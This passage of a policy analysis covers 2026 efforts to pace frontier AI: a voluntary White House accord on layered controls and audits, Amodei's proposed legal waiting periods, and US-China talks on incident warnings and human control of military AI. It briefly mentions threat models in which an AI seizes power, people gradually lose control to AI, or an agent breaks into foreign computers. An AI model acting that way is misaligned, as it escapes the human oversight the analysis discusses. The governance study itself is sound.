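On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

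The one-page text, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks these controls and makes sure the company fixes any problems
- an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls independently
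- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards, and wrote that turning the four layers into law over time might make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and carries no penalties. It does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. The accord also does not address how fast the companies may develop AI.

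Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". The race continued on the day of the accord, when OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more capable and independent (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Gan applied his model of three racing companies to the accord and concluded that it would not slow them down, because it changes neither the contest for the prize nor the externality. The audits could still make AI safer if they led to more or better safety work, but the companies would offset part of the gain by putting more computing power into capability research.

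| Change from the race | Capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| Safety work doubles, from 5% to 10% of computing power | 59% | 68% |
| Safety research becomes 25% more productive | 61% | 66% |
| One company limits its capability research to 10% | 10%, rivals 46% | 68% |
| A binding rule limits every company to 10% | 10% | 52% |

If the companies had not sped up in response to the more productive safety research, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen to 63 per cent instead of 66. A law requiring the four layers would still let each company choose its speed. In the model, a voluntary promise to go slowly would not last either, because each company would gain by breaking it.

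The result follows almost directly from how Gan models the accord, as a change in safety work with no limit on speed. It explains well what the accord leaves out, but it doesn't measure how the signatories behaved. The model also omits the possibility that outside audits could help companies trust each other enough to slow down later. The accord does little to build that trust, because the auditors report to each company's own board and the company doesn't have to share the audit findings with its rivals or the public.

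### A speed limit in law

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which moved the emphasis from agreements between companies to legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposes five principles for a law on frontier AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* sets out what they would involve:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
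- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- evaluators inside each company with access like that of employees
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successor
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances further.

The waiting period is the most direct limit on speed. A company can now immediately use a new model to help build the next, so each generation may arrive faster than the last. With a 90-day wait, at most about four generations a year could each help build the next, even if training took no time, and with a 60-day wait, about six. But the rule would not limit how much each generation improved on the last. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI objected that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

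Anthropic had already imposed a shorter wait on itself. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company must keep any new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. It had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It had paused general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. Amodei said that no accident had prompted the training delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January.

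Like the hockey players, Anthropic waits 14 days on its own but would accept 60 to 90 days if the law bound everyone. The difference may roughly reflect how much competition shortens Anthropic's wait. But Amodei may also expect future models to need longer study, or he may have asked for more than he thinks Congress will give.

It is less clear that Anthropic would vote for a pause. Its institute said in June that it expected to join one if rivals verifiably did so, but in November Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he feared that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if it covered every country. His answer would help show whether competition keeps Anthropic from pausing or whether it simply wants to go on.

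Anthropic's lobbying also raises doubts about what legislation it would support. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI liked the essay but pointed out that the company had backed only one federal bill, its own October draft. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. In the essay, Amodei says he wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and promises to make such legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes testing this by writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

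Other critics doubt that any such bill would be enough. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become, so companies could continue dangerous work with an official "stamp of approval". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says the plan has no safeguard against regulators who misuse the power to shut AI down.

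### What had been carried out by December

Amodei's plan had advanced furthest on evaluators. Anthropic had begun working with them, and OpenAI had let some in too. But Mowshowitz judged in December that neither company was giving them the full access of an employee, because both had intellectual property to protect. This is a mild form of the inspection problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. It matters more than the plan's other shortfalls because Amodei calls evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

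The companies had not agreed on any binding limit on speed. Six of them signed the accord in less than three weeks, so they were able to reach an agreement, but they chose terms that required them to give up little. Competition is only one possible reason. Competition law discouraged a private pact, the President opposed a binding rule, and Musk, at least, did not expect research to slow at all. Because these obstacles were all present at once, no one can tell from the failure to agree on speed which of them was decisive.

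Anthropic's training delay, like OpenAI's pauses before it, shows that a company can slow down without a promise from its rivals. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although Hassabis had supported pacing in September. Those releases came before Amodei announced the delay, so they were not a response to it, and they do not directly measure how fast Google's research is moving.

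Spending commitments may make longer delays harder. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic had committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over a decade and could not cancel about 80 per cent of it. The company would have to pay these bills during a pause, but it could use the computers to serve more customers instead of training new models. The commitments are therefore a stronger reason to keep selling AI than to keep making it more capable.

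A binding limit would therefore probably have to come from Congress. Several bills were already before it, including the Frontier Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The bill would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if that development posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", but it would not set a general limit on the pace of development.

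Democrats won control of both houses in November, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House, but a strong law would still be difficult to pass. Supporters could probably find the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to defy the President.

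## The United States and China: is there a race, and can the two talk?

When President Trump rejected the calls for pacing in September 2026, he also said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Many American opponents of a slowdown similarly argue that Chinese companies would carry on even if Congress made every American company hold back. This objection is strong if China is racing for the same prize, the prize is worth the danger, and the two governments can't agree on limits.

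### What each country is competing for

An "AI race" can be a contest to build the most capable AI, to get the most economic use out of it, or to gain a military advantage. A government may compete hard in one of these contests and barely in another.

The Chinese government wants to lead in AI. In 2017 its cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and described AI as a new focus of international competition. The government's more detailed targets are for the use of AI. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent take-up of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Neither document sets a date for AGI or a goal of reaching superintelligence first. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. The head of Alibaba, for example, has made AGI the company's primary objective (Amadori,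 Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*).

American policy mixes several goals. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", but the goal it describes is the world's largest AI ecosystem, which would let the country set global standards and bring economic and military benefits. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a race needs a finish line, such as AI powerful enough to let its owner dominate everyone else. By that definition, competing for a larger share of the market would not be a race to AGI.

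Private investors put about $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and about $9 billion into Chinese AI, according to Stanford University's AI Index. These figures leave out government money, which matters more in China, and they reflect companies' ambitions more than their governments'.

The chip trade is a better guide to what the governments want. The Trump administration lets Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under licence, although newer chips remain off limits. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. China, for its part, has not bought all the chips it could. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Chinese customers had ordered few H200s while China built up its own chip industry, according to The Straits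 Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government set on reaching superintelligence within a few years would probably buy every good chip it could. China seems to care more about not depending on American suppliers, although that independence would also help it in a longer race.

Military competition is easier to see. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an adversary does. The American plan also calls for US forces to adopt AI faster, and neither goal requires superintelligence.

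### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best-known early version of this case in 2024. He argued that once AI can do AI research, progress may become so fast that a lead of a few months separates roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. The leading country could then build weapons and defences that would overwhelm its rivals' armed forces, including their nuclear deterrents. He concluded that the free world's survival was at stake. Amadori and colleagues call this view the "dominance doctrine".

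Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a healthy lead could use some of that time to make its AI safe. Once an American victory was certain, the United States would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting rules on safety and on the spread of superintelligence. Some supporters of racing add that researchers learn to control advanced AI mainly by working on it, so a slowdown would delay safety research too.

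Current defenders make a simpler case. "It does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this," Bessent told a congressional committee in September 2026, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. He wanted to keep advanced chips from other countries and accused Chinese developers of stealing from American models through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic shares part of this view, although he wants the industry to slow down. In his September essay, he warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" and supported the chip restrictions. Supporting the restrictions is compatible with wanting a slowdown, because a larger lead would let American companies slow down with less risk of falling behind.

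The plan works only if the leading country uses its lead to work on safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would. When Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, that September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China would stand by while the United States pulled ahead and then accept its terms. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator in the United States.

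### A story that could make itself true

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned that describing AI development as a race for strategic advantage could be harmful even if nobody was racing. This description could discourage careful deliberation and cooperation, and it could persuade governments to start a real race, in which they would have reason to cut corners on safety. The situation resembles a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best to cooperate only if the others do, so a government that believes its rival is racing has reason to race too. A Cold War precedent is the missile gap, the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, which contributed to an American buildup.

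Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. They agree that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, and they see less secrecy and less control over technology than in the nuclear arms race. They note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain if the government fears China more than it fears AI. Some of the people who tell the story probably believe it.

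China's 2017 plan shows that Americans did not invent the competition, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves cited China's ambition to lead. But the public documents do not show a state effort to reach superintelligence before anyone else. This is fairly weak evidence that no such effort exists, since a government might hide one, and it applies only to the present. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, and a Chinese government that came to believe this would have a reason to race whatever Americans said.

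It is harder to show that American talk of a race has changed Chinese behaviour. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus in China that tighter American controls will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency, and the small number of H200 orders is consistent with that view. But the controls could have had this effect without any talk of a race.

### Why a likely winner might still refuse to race

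Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also co-wrote the paper on the triple risk, make an argument that does not depend on China's intentions. They grant most of what supporters of racing believe, including that AGI may come soon and that whoever controls it could dominate the world. Under those assumptions, the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then object that this view overrates winning, because the winner faces the dangers of the race too. Its own AGI might seize power. A small group might use an obedient AGI to rule everyone else. A frightened rival might attack before the race is over. Rapid change might break down one social system after another, or people might gradually hand over so much to AI that they lose control without any single disaster. They point out that these dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one still has to address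 the others.

Small risks can therefore add up. If racing created five independent dangers with a 5 per cent chance each, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 23 per cent. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, that is more than twice the risk worth taking under the formula in the LessWrong post. The benefit of winning is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who doubt that even superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, and others who expect spies to erase any lead.

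Dangers on that scale can turn the game into a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may still be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that each side can influence the other through cooperation or deterrence. Nobody has measured the risks, so someone who thinks all five are tiny will not accept the argument. It does show that even proof that China is racing would not be enough to establish that the United States should race too.

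The risk of war is uncertain. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over data centres, particularly while officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. They worry more that a race could turn a crisis over Taiwan into a war. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

### What the race argument does to debate

A person who proposes a safety rule in Washington has to explain why it would not help China. This demand rests on what Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety oversight because speed matters more to its security. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. The next month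 OpenAI told the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters said the United States would lose the race without it. Abiri argues that the same reasoning has reduced international coordination to unenforceable declarations of principle.

The argument is influential, but it has not always prevented regulation. The Senate removed the ten-year ban by 99 votes to 1, and California passed its law on frontier AI a few months later. China has also regulated AI despite its rivalry with the United States. Since 2023, many companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public there. Those rules deal largely with content the government considers harmful, so they are weak evidence of how seriously it takes the loss of control over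 AI.

Abiri also disputes the reasoning itself, partly because leads in AI disappear quickly. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Giving up lasting safeguards for such a brief advantage makes little sense if progress continues at an ordinary pace. Aschenbrenner would answer that a few months could be decisive once AI improves itself. They therefore disagree mostly about whether AI will start to improve itself rapidly.

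Abiri's account of how people have used the race argument does not prove that they would have supported regulation without it. Companies and politicians who dislike regulation can cite China even if the race is not their reason for opposing it. The argument also seems to restrain proposals more than warnings. Amodei could say that AI might cause a catastrophe and still lead a large company, but when he asked the government to slow development down, the President cited China in response.

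### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2023 Xi and President Biden met in California and authorised official talks on the dangers of AI. The delegations met in Switzerland the next year. According to four attendees quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

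The two leaders nevertheless agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up anything it was known to want, and the understanding includes no inspections. It is also narrow, since AI could still help detect an attack or recommend a response.

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks and found little interest. That changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. Trump visited Beijing in May, and Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun then announced that the leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI (Gong, 2026, *U.S., China agree to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI*). Bessent told CNBC that such talks were possible because "we are in the lead" (*U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). Neither government's summary of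 the summit explicitly mentioned their competition over technology (CSIS, *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*).

At their next meeting, in Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House named the wider talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A few days later Guo was still calling the talks an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" and said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

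The details of the incident channel remained undecided. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects that a warning would be triggered if, for example, an AI agent broke into computers in the other country. He told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that each government would first need a system that makes its companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning. California's law sends most such reports to a state office, so the federal government would need its own way to get them.

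Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. His account is the only source for this, as VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the meeting. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general remark by Xi, reported by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. That was already Chinese policy, and a Chinese vice foreign minister had asked for the same thing at the UN Security Council in September 2025, according to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*.

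### Talking without governments

Scientists and former officials from the two countries have gone further in private. In March 2024 a group that included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met in Beijing and proposed "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.

Diplomats call such unofficial meetings "Track Two". Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who has taken part in them, says that the 2024 nuclear understanding "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue", according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). As a participant, he has a reason to think well of the meetings. A clearer precedent came after China cut off military talks in 2022, when American officials used unofficial meetings to test ideas for resuming them and then took the results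 into formal negotiations.

Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, attended several unofficial discussions of AI in Shanghai and Beijing in summer 2026. She says people can discuss sensitive matters more candidly there, without feeling they need to reach a consensus that would become public. Her account suggests that officials stay quiet partly out of fear of how a concession would look, as well as fear of giving away secrets. But the people who speak freely at these meetings cannot commit their governments to anything.

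### Beijing's answer to pacing

Two days after Amodei published his September essay, Guo responded to the industry leaders' calls for a slowdown. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), he said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance, and he called for open and inclusive development. Xinhua's report includes no comment from him on whether China would slow down if the United States did.

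Some Western coverage attributed a sharper description of the essay, "Cold War playbook", to the Chinese government. The phrase came from an editorial in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper. According to the Korea Times, the editorial also described the essay as "packed with containment provisions targeting China". The newspaper's view matters because the government controls it, but an editorial doesn't commit anyone to a negotiating position.

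The complaint has some basis. Amodei wanted China to join in pacing while the United States kept the most advanced chips from it. A Chinese official who took the danger seriously could still refuse those terms, because they would preserve an American lead. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds. So we can't tell from China's reaction how it would answer an offer that treated both countries alike, and neither government has publicly made one.

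### Why the talks leave out speed

The table compares the main subjects by how far the two governments have got and how much an agreement would affect their competition.

| Subject | Progress by November 2026 | Effect on who is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Agreed in 2024 | Almost none |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Agreed, according to Bessent | Small, unless machines acting alone would be much faster |
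| Warnings about serious incidents | Channel agreed, details open | Small, though a warning may reveal capabilities |
| Testing models before release | Exchange of methods expected | Small |
| Terrorists and criminals using AI | Possible subject of later talks | Almost none |
| Export controls on chips | In dispute | Large |
| Speed of AI development | No announced talks | Large |

As one would expect of rivals, the two governments have made progress only on agreements that leave their relative positions unchanged. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which may be why they could reach it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks these limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

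A greater sense of danger seems to have led the United States and China to talk, as most of the formal models would predict. Rivalry does not explain the timing, because it was as strong in spring 2026 as it had been a year earlier. What had changed was that the American government had become more worried about what AI could do. Chinese officials who had treated runaway AI as an academic question in 2024 were now in a dialogue that may cover uncontrollable agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

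Their silence about speed also has other explanations. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and his administration has resisted strict rules at home too, so it might refuse a speed limit even without competition from China. Verification is another obstacle. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argue safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That prospect gives Beijing as much reason to hold back as it gives Washington to talk, much as Coe and Vaynman found with weapons inspections.
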